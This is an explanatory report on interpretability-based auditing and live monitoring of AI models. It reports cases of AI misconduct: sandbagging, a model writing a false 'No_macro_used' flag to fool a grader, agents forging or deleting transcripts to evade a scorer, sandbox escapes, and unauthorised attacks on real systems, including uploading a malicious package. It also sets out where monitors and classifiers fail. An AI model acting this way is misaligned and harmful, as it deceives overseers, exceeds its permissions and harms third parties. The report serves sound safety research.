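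There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A model with a goal of its own might change its behaviour to avoid detection, which Cedar had no reason to do. It might also perform well whenever it seemed to be in training and continue to sandbag elsewhere, which would make training on a correct solution less effective than it was in the game.

The goal in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test may also have been easier to find because the model had read documents that listed its biases and presented them as a known phenomenon. These gave the model a ready-made concept that connected the recipes to the medical advice. If a goal grew gradually out of thousands of rewards, the model might have no such concept, and an autoencoder might then describe each odd behaviour without connecting it to the others.

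Researchers can make planted goals more realistic, for example by teaching a model facts about its situation and letting it work out its own strategy. But greater realism makes them less certain what the goal is, because they then have to check whether the model believes those facts and why it acts as it does. These checks raise the same problems as labelling deception.

### How a test could measure coverage

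None of these experiments measured what share of a model's concepts a method could read. Each had one or a few targets, such as harm, reward hacking, sandbagging or a planted goal. A method could find every target and still miss most of what the model represented.

The model with the planted goal comes closest to a test of coverage, because researchers know of 47 biases it learned to act on and can count how many an investigator finds. Natural language autoencoders did not significantly change the number found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoders mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed to its cause.

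Auditors could in principle also use planted behaviours to estimate how many others remain undiscovered. Suppose an audit finds 30 of the 47 planted behaviours, along with 60 that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the audit has found about 64 percent of each, which leaves about 34 unplanted behaviours undiscovered. But the estimate depends on this assumption, and nobody yet knows whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than the ones that ordinary training produces.

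## Audits of released models and investigations of incidents

Developers also examine the internals of models in which nobody has planted a goal, before release and after incidents. They don't know in advance what there is to find, so they have to back up what they read in the activations with other evidence, such as training data or the effect of changing a prompt.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

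In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hundred scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80 percent it said it suspected a test (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

To see whether the suspicion explained the good behaviour, Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent it. They found some by comparing activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" with those for "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. With some directions it also began to misbehave, in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases, although the rate was 0 to 5 percent in most settings. Random directions had neither effect, so the changes were not simply the result of disturbing the model.

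A model with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent could plausibly pass a hundred tests, so 8 or 9 percent is higher than a developer would expect from the original result. It is the highest figure from several settings, so chance probably inflated it somewhat. Even at that rate, the model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved about 11 percent of the time. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic did not consider the effect malicious. The researchers thought that suspecting a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. But a developer who relied on the clean tests would underestimate how often the model misbehaves in use, whether it was scheming or had only been reminded.

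OpenAI and Apollo Research obtained a similar result in 2025 by editing a model's written reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Removing remarks about being tested increased the model's covert actions, and adding such remarks reduced them. This method can't remove test awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

### Awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not state

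In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder to the run, and one description it produced included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

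They then measured how common this was across 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. An AI grader decided whether each description referred to a test, and they counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions themselves and agreed with the grader on 97 percent of them.

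Internally measured awareness of being tested was above 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. Stated awareness was above 5 percent only on the blackmail evaluation.

The researchers chose 5 percent because the method had flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Fifty sessions are too few to estimate this baseline precisely. If the true rate were 10 percent, a sample of that size would still contain two or fewer flagged sessions about 11 percent of the time. A result slightly above 5 percent is therefore weak evidence of awareness.

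Counting a transcript because of a single description also makes the result sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, the method would flag about 5 percent of transcripts because of these errors alone. But if signs of awareness appeared at only 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss all of them about 78 percent of the time.

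On the blackmail evaluation, the internal measure of test awareness was lower than the stated one. The model's remarks about being tested took up a small part of a long response. But the internal method's descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens next to those remarks, so the method clearly missed a concept that the model had just put into words.

### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

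Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so they varied things that should make the belief more or less likely and checked whether their measure changed accordingly.

Measured awareness was low on ordinary conversations and coding sessions and generally higher on evaluations. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts for 11 of the evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be chance.

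Finally, they edited the activations using a direction found by comparing a prompt that mentioned testing with one that did not. On six evaluations, adding the direction raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it. This check is less convincing than the one with rewritten prompts, because an accurate autoencoder should detect a concept researchers have just inserted, whether or not the model normally represents its suspicions that way.

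The rewritten prompts avoid this problem because they change only the text. But the text of an exam question contains signs of an exam, and a description might include them without the model having concluded anything. The grader was supposed to exclude such cases, and did not count "Indian chemistry exam format", for instance. The result depends more on how well the grader does this than on any other step, and the researchers found this part the hardest to design.

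Together, the checks show that the measure rises and falls with how much a situation resembles a test, but they do not show that it measures the model's confidence that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a measured awareness of 20 percent does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time.

It would take less effort to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. But the question might prompt the model to work out something it had not considered earlier, and a deceptive model could lie. A linear probe might also avoid these problems, and the researchers do not claim that only autoencoders can.

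### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user who mentioned vodka received a reply in Russian. The word does not seem to explain the reply, because Russian appeared in the autoencoder's descriptions before the model had reached "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

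In five conversations of this kind, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. A model could learn from such examples to guess a user's native language from slight clues. They later found such examples in the training data.

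This is probably the most convincing result of the audit, because the faulty examples exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate. Proving that these examples caused the behaviour would require a further test, such as training a model without them. The internals helped the researchers decide where to look for the cause, but were not needed to detect the problem, since anyone could see that the replies were in Russian.

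In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A diagram of which features influenced the output supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem and influenced the output more than the tool's result did.

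The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone. This is plausible, but it partly assumes that the earlier descriptions did not leave out a plan.

### Claude Mythos Preview's false marker

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first shared only with selected partners in 2026, produced a more worrying example. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the autoencoder described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", according to The Decoder.

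The Decoder calls this a deliberate attempt to deceive the suspected grader, which the evidence does not establish. Anyone can read the false variable in the code, but the descriptions add a motive, which is harder to check. A person who saw the code might well guess the same motive, and the autoencoder could have generated a similar explanation from an activation that represented only the macro and the variable. A better test would be to change the supposed motive in the activation and see whether the model still wrote the variable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran that kind of experiment on Opus 4.6, in the task where the prompt rewarded even numbers.

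monkfrom.earth, a personal blog, gives a figure from Anthropic's audit for how often Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. This happened in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, usually without the model saying so. Transformer also reports that Mythos Preview appeared to show more evaluation awareness than Opus 4.6. The 29 percent is hard to compare with the Opus results, because such figures depend heavily on which tests researchers use and how many tokens they sample.

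### How much written reasoning still reveals

Written reasoning can be hard to use even when it is available. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models used words such as "watchers" and "marinade" far more than normal, often with unclear meanings. They also found that one model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong ones. That reasoning was informative only to someone who compared it with the submitted answers. According to monkfrom.earth, Mythos Preview's visible reasoning also did not match what it did when it continued a compromising course of action.

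The text of some later models may show an overseer more about one concept, the suspicion of being tested, than the text of earlier models did. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, state this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says, however, that the suspicion makes it harder to predict what the models will do in real use.

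Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping a weakened sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Better training may explain the whole improvement, but some of it may disappear in use if Mythos 5.2 recognises tests more often and behaves better when it does. Suppressing the model's representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, could help to tell the two explanations apart.

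Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports, from the system card, that Anthropic also found stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.2 than in earlier models, though not strong enough to overturn Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. A model that can hide more could make its written reasoning less useful to an overseer, but the ability alone does not show that it does so.

Some developers may stop building models that produce readable reasoning. In latent reasoning, a model passes activations from one step to the next instead of writing words, which takes fewer steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared how well monitors work on models that reason in words and models that don't.

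The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a user saying what they thought the answer was. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitors saw only the version with the hint. Because every hint was correct, a monitor could not detect reliance just by noticing a wrong answer.

A probe on the model's activations at the answer was the most consistently good monitor, whether or not the model reasoned in words. On maths problems, monitors that read the written reasoning could match the probe, because the working sometimes contradicted the answer. If the working leads to 50 but the model gives the user's suggested answer of 60, a reader can tell that the 60 didn't come from the working. On common-sense questions, many lines of reasoning support the same answer, so the text gave fewer signs of where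 the answer came from.

The signal therefore remained in the activations even when the model wrote no reasoning. But these models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers had fine-tuned them to rely on hints. They also trained the probe on labelled examples of the exact behaviour it had to detect. On unfamiliar data, monitoring still worked fairly well for maths but got worse for the common-sense questions.

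These findings show that the value of written reasoning varies a great deal with the task and the model. They come from different models and tests, so they do not measure a steady decline in how much it reveals. Two groups of incidents in 2026 illustrate both extremes of this variation.

### What Claude believed while it attacked real systems

In 2026, four Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each had to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

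Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 runs. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python users install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Anthropic used several methods to find out whether the model really believed that:

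| Method | Finding |
|---|---|
| Reading the model's reasoning | It clearly treated evidence as real at 1% of its actions |
| Showing each tool result to a separate copy of the model | The copy judged 79% of the results likely to be real |
| Asking whether its actions could do real harm | It acknowledged this 13% of the time, and 27% when told that the answer was private |
| Comparing activations with those that usually precede certain words | Words of doubt, such as "perhaps", registered at 11.6% of tokens where the model called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparison text |
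| Describing activations with an autoencoder | Descriptions treated the environment as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated |

Anthropic also replayed the incident with altered evidence. Just before the model committed to uploading the package, extra signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which it called the network real from about 11 to 88 percent. But it went ahead with the upload about 45 percent of the time with or without these signs. Only an explicit message that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

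These replays are much stronger evidence than the activation readings, because they show that what the model said about its environment had little influence on what it did. Anthropic regards the internal results as inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt. To interpret the 44 actions, an overseer would need to know how often descriptions call a simulated environment real. A model that writes "this is a simulation" may also represent the possibility that the environment is real in order to reject it.

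The autoencoder's descriptions also showed signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. One read "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this could just describe the text, since the model was arguing that its situation was simulated.

A second incident involved an unreleased research model. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers. It still continued in 210 of those 225, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoder found consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. That comparison would be weak if it used only the other 15 of those 225 answers, because a rate of 10 in 210 predicts fewer than one case in 15.

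In the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, Anthropic could identify from text alone, without reading any activations, that the model mistakenly assumed it had permission to attack. The model wrote that its target was a real company, and when asked, it usually said that it had permission. A banner denying permission cut attacks and other access from about 69 to 23 percent of replays, and a direct note from the operator cut them to zero.

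The incidents also show that written reasoning can help or mislead a monitor. In a test by Anthropic, a monitor that reads transcripts after the event flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. By contrast, the monitor detected the incident involving the unreleased research model only because the model had identified the harm in its written reasoning.

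### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Henry, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from a message board the agents had used.

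The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and they researched ways to forge, edit or delete them. METR found that they had altered parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no use of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either. This is good evidence that neither report describes an analysis of a model's internals, though OpenAI could have done one without publishing it. METR wrote that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either.

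Access to the model matters because a transcript does not contain activations. Investigators can usually recompute the activations by running the saved text through the model again, but they need its weights to do this. If an agent has altered the text, the recomputed activations will differ from the originals. Saving some activation readings during the run would avoid both problems.

It is unclear how much internal readings would have added in this case. Henry cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing methods struggle with large models acting over long periods in complex environments. OpenAI said that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the agents' text contained enough to raise an alarm, but OpenAI's claim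 was made after the event and is weaker evidence than an actual alarm would have been.

### Estimating what investigators missed

Anthropic's audit before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The company had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and that could not be solved using only the permitted targets. A method for reading activations could not have found the model's reaction to that situation in tests that did not include it.

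Anthropic has a better idea of how well it searched its transcripts. The July review missed some runs with internet access, and the company found the fourth incident among them in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful check, though it does not prove that none remained.

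Researchers cannot check the internal readings in this way, because they have no list of Mythos 5's actual doubts. The autoencoder found signs of doubt at 44 of 234 actions. Assuming none were false alarms, the model had doubts at about 49 actions if the autoencoder detects 90 percent of them, and at about 176 if it detects 25 percent. The first figure would suggest occasional doubt and the second doubt most of the time, and researchers cannot tell from the 44 readings which is closer to the truth.

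Anthropic also chose which cases to publish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their cases partly to familiarise readers with the method, so readers cannot tell from them how often an auditor reads hundreds of descriptions and learns nothing. The September assessment concentrates on three incidents and gives the fourth only a preliminary review. It omits another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in that incident after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

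Outside investigators could reduce selection bias by looking for cases that the developer did not choose. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine its four incidents for at least eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. It would still need a separate way to establish what the models believed.

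## Monitors that run during deployment

A live monitor has to check millions of conversations, nearly all of them harmless, without slowing the model down or blocking many ordinary users. Developers keep this manageable by looking for one or a few concepts chosen beforehand.

### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt, but not while it writes its answer. Harmful cybersecurity requests look a lot like legitimate ones, such as a question about how attackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

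The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average, which works badly on long prompts. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains an attack request of 100 tokens. If each token in the request scores +5 and every other token scores −1, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

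score = max over runs of (α₁v₁ + ... + α₁₀v₁₀) / (α₁ + ... + α₁₀)

Here v is a token's score and α is its weight, and the probe computes both from the activation. In the example, a run of tokens inside the request averages 5 regardless of the prompt's length. The researchers trained this probe only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

They compared it with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which received a prompt asking it to classify the text:

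| Input | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms on harmless input** | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long conversations about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
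| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The new design almost solves the problem of length, but it still misses a quarter of the gradual attacks and more than two-fifths of the disguised ones. Keeping the highest score also makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, which have more chances to produce a high score by accident. One variant flagged 82 percent of the very long harmless prompts.

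Kramár and colleagues ranked the monitors by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.64 percent and Flash 2.04 percent. They claim at one point that one of their probes outperformed every language model, but by their own figures both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than all the probes.

As in the laboratory comparison by Guan and colleagues, the probe's advantage is that it needs less computation. It uses less than a ten-thousandth of what Flash does. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two, using the probe's result in clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Flash. With 8 percent of prompts going to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide.

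A second stage is hard to avoid when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks. At the rates for short prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only 1.3 percent of its alarms would be correct. That is accurate enough for choosing which prompts to check further, but not for refusing them.

Google has put probes against cyberattacks into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work, so the deployed probes may differ from those in the table.

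### Questions about weapons to Claude

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block exchanges that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first version, separate language models read the user's prompt and Claude's answer. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

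Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that uses a probe for most of the work:

1. At each token, a linear probe combines activations from every layer of Claude into one score.
2. A running average smooths the scores, so that a single odd token cannot trigger an alarm.
3. If the average passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task reads the exchange.
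4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score and blocks the exchange if the result is high enough.

Training this probe raises a difficulty that does not come up when a monitor judges finished text. Each training label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token as it arrives. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent estimate of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token t by

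wₜ = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

where z is the smoothed score. A token with a score of +4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal.

The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 against about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data. About 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded when the probe read every layer, and more succeeded when it read fewer. The probe almost matched the fine-tuned Haiku model, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

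The two monitors also made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. This is some evidence that activations provide information beyond what a good monitor gets from text. But the probe used activations from Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, so some of the benefit may come from Sonnet's greater ability in the subject.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the complete system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which scored exchanges without blocking them. The probe sent 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage. The system would have refused 0.05 percent of all traffic, or one in every 110 exchanges that the probe passed on. It used 3.5 percent as much computation as a version of the first-generation system rebuilt for the comparison. If that rebuilt version adds 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run Claude, as the original did,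 the new system adds about 0.8 percent.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent published in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic. A two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036 percent. The probe mainly reduced the amount of computation that monitoring requires.

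Anthropic also paid people to attack the system, which is a harder test of unfamiliar inputs than a fixed set of prompts. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. People had found 13 such attacks on the older system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The new system is probably harder to defeat, but this count alone doesn't establish it.

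Cunningham and colleagues say the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their figures for refusals and escalations come from the shadow run, so they do not measure how users behave once the system starts blocking them.

### Personal data at Rakuten

The Japanese technology company Rakuten uses a monitor to find names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so that it can remove them before further processing. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the monitor reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the one answering the user. A sparse autoencoder converts each activation into values for 32,768 features, which a classifier uses to label every token.

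To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained the classifier on invented messages, although it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features lost less accuracy on real data than probes on raw activations did. Most earlier comparisons had favoured raw activations. Goodfire suggests that its results differ partly because its training data and real data differed more than in those comparisons.

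The monitor reached an F1 score of 96 percent, compared with 51 percent when Goodfire asked the same Llama model to find the data. Larger language models that performed about as well cost between 10 and 500 times as much. But an even smaller model, fine-tuned to read the text, matched the monitor at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire sees flexibility as the advantage of its approach, since a developer can add another probe without retraining the existing ones.

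This monitor is a text classifier that uses Llama's internal representations. It never reads the activations of Rakuten's main model, so it doesn't show what that model represents. The Gemini and Claude probes do read the activations of the models they protect, but they too detect something that is mostly there in the text.

### Reward hacking in open models

A monitor for reward hacking targets something closer to the hidden motives that overseers worry about. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) reports a direction in the activations of open models that accompanies cheating on coding tasks. The direction comes from comparing average activations on simple synthetic examples of code. One of the internet passages that activated it most strongly was about computers built to be fast only during speed tests.

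According to Goodfire, probes for this signal caught cases that language models missed when they read the chain of thought. The probes also reportedly worked on data well beyond their training examples. These are the company's claims about its own method. The title also claims more than such evidence can support, because a direction that is active when a model cheats may represent the topic of cheating rather than the model's judgment of its own conduct.

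Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs by three leading open models on three benchmarks. Its examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. At these rates, a monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time. A more useful measure is how many honest runs a probe leaves unflagged while still flagging the rest, which depends on whether a run counts as honest when the model merely recognises a test.

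Goodfire proposes using the probes to monitor training runs, where developers could respond to an alarm by pausing the run or repairing a task that encourages cheating. Training a model against a monitor can weaken the signal the monitor relies on. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) acknowledges this problem for written reasoning.

### More topics and new models

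Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, propose the broadest of the recent live monitors. It labels each token with one of seven business topics, such as legal or financial matters, so a company could notice when its billing assistant starts to give tax advice. They observe that existing probes each target a single yes-or-no property and that most judge a whole prompt or response.

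The researchers trained the monitor on 7,000 invented conversations that Google's small Gemma 3 models read but did not write, then used it while those models were writing. This works because an activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so the model computes it the same way in both cases. The monitor's F1 score fell by at most 5 points when the researchers inserted digressions, removed topics or changed their order. Those changes are mild compared with what a user trying to evade detection might do, and the seven topics are easy to see in the text.

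Extending such a monitor to thousands of concepts would also make it expensive to maintain, because a probe's weights apply to one model's activations. A new model normally needs new labelled examples and new probes. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to avoid this by describing each activation by its angles to the activations for several hundred reference texts:

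r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), angle(h(x), h(a₂)), ...]

Here h(x) is the activations from all layers for the text x, joined together, and each a is a reference text. If texts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in another, the two models' lists of angles will be alike even when their activations have different lengths.

On average, a probe moved to another model in this way kept at least 85 percent of its advantage over guessing. At 85 percent, an AUROC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.88. Results varied a lot by task: probes that predicted the right answer to science questions lost almost nothing, while on a test of common misconceptions the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73. Some transfers failed even though a new probe trained on the target model could still detect the property. A developer would therefore have to test each moved probe on labelled examples, so moving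 probes saves less work than it first seems to.

### Ten thousand detectors at once

An overseer might try to approach complete monitoring by running a separate detector for every concept worth an alarm. If each of N detectors raises a false alarm on a fraction q of harmless responses, independently of the others, the share of harmless responses with at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If 10,000 detectors err independently and each has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm on a harmless prompt is 63 percent. The selected Gemini probe has a false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent on ordinary coding prompts. A hundred such detectors would flag about half of those prompts.

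Raising every threshold reduces the false alarms but also makes the detectors miss more. Suppose each detector's scores follow a bell curve, and that the concept it looks for raises the average score by four standard deviations. This would be an excellent detector, with an AUROC of 0.998. The table gives the result of running 10,000 of them:

| False-alarm rate of each detector | Harmless responses with an alarm | Cases each detector catches |
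|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 61% |
| 1 in 177,000 | 5.5% | 35% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 23% |
| 1 in 20 million | 0.05% | 9% |

The second row matches the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe sends to its second stage, and the last row matches the share that the whole system refuses. One of these detectors would catch 76 percent of its cases if it ran alone with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, but 9 percent if it were one of 10,000 detectors that together could flag no more than 0.05 percent of harmless responses. Monitoring every concept could therefore make an overseer worse at catching the few things that matter most.

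The calculation assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently. If they tend to make mistakes on the same odd responses, fewer responses will trigger an alarm, and the thresholds can be lower. An overseer can also log most concepts without raising an alarm. A log entry for "French" or "money" matters only if somebody searches the log after an incident, so the calculation applies only to concepts that would lead to some action.

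A false-alarm rate of 1 in 20 million would also be very hard to confirm. By the statistical rule of three, showing it with 95 percent confidence takes about 60 million responses without a false alarm. The developer would have to know that the concept was absent from all of them.

Dictionaries avoid the need to train 10,000 separate detectors, but reading them takes a lot of computation. A standard layer with activations of 4,096 numbers has about 200 million weights. An encoder for 12 million features, the number in use in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, would have about 49 billion. Running it at every token would take roughly 240 times as much computation as the layer it reads, whereas the probe and classifier that monitor for weapons add around 1 percent.

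### Who would read the record

Someone would also have to make sense of the readings. If 300 features are active per token at each layer, a 1,000-token answer from a model with 60 layers produces 18 million entries. A person reading one entry per second for eight hours a day would need 625 days. Many entries would repeat from layer to layer, since the residual stream keeps much of its earlier contents. Even if merging the repeats left only one entry in 60, the same person would need more than ten days to read the entries for a single answer.

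Another AI model would therefore have to read the record. At five tokens per entry, checking a 1,000-token answer would mean reading 90 million tokens, or 1.5 million after the merging. The model would also need to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one entry in a million, it would still raise 18 false alarms per answer on the full record.

The overseer would have to trust this reader's judgement about which entries matter. A plausible explanation can mislead a model as well as a person, as Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's transcript monitor. A record of concepts might contain the same excuses, because a model that argues its target is simulated also represents the idea of a simulation.

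The overseer would also have to trust the reader to report what it finds. A reader capable enough to understand a frontier model may have come out of similar training, with the same blind spots or unwanted goals. Monitoring the reader's own concepts would only produce another record that somebody has to read. Kramár and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues to combine trusted weak models, untrusted strong models, and limited human review. Here, a small, well-tested model might discard the routine entries, a stronger one explain the rest, and people check a sample of both.

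Developers could test the reader by adding known warning signs to harmless records and counting how many it reports. This would measure its accuracy on the kinds of sign they thought to add, but they would learn less about how it handles concepts no one expected. The test would also prove little if the reader recognised the planted signs as a test.

### What the laboratories now aim for

In 2025, Dario Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This is much more modest than seeing every concept. A few dozen good detectors could meet the goal if they covered the common problems, even if they missed most of what the model represents. Without an estimate of how many problems there are, it would still be hard to tell whether the goal had been met.

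Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had turned away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, on 1 December 2025. The team now tries to solve problems that directly obstruct safe advanced AI, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures its progress by experiment. Five of the seven researchers behind the Gemini probes also signed this statement, and the probes are a good example of the approach. They reveal little about how Gemini works, but they have measurable error rates and led to a working safeguard.

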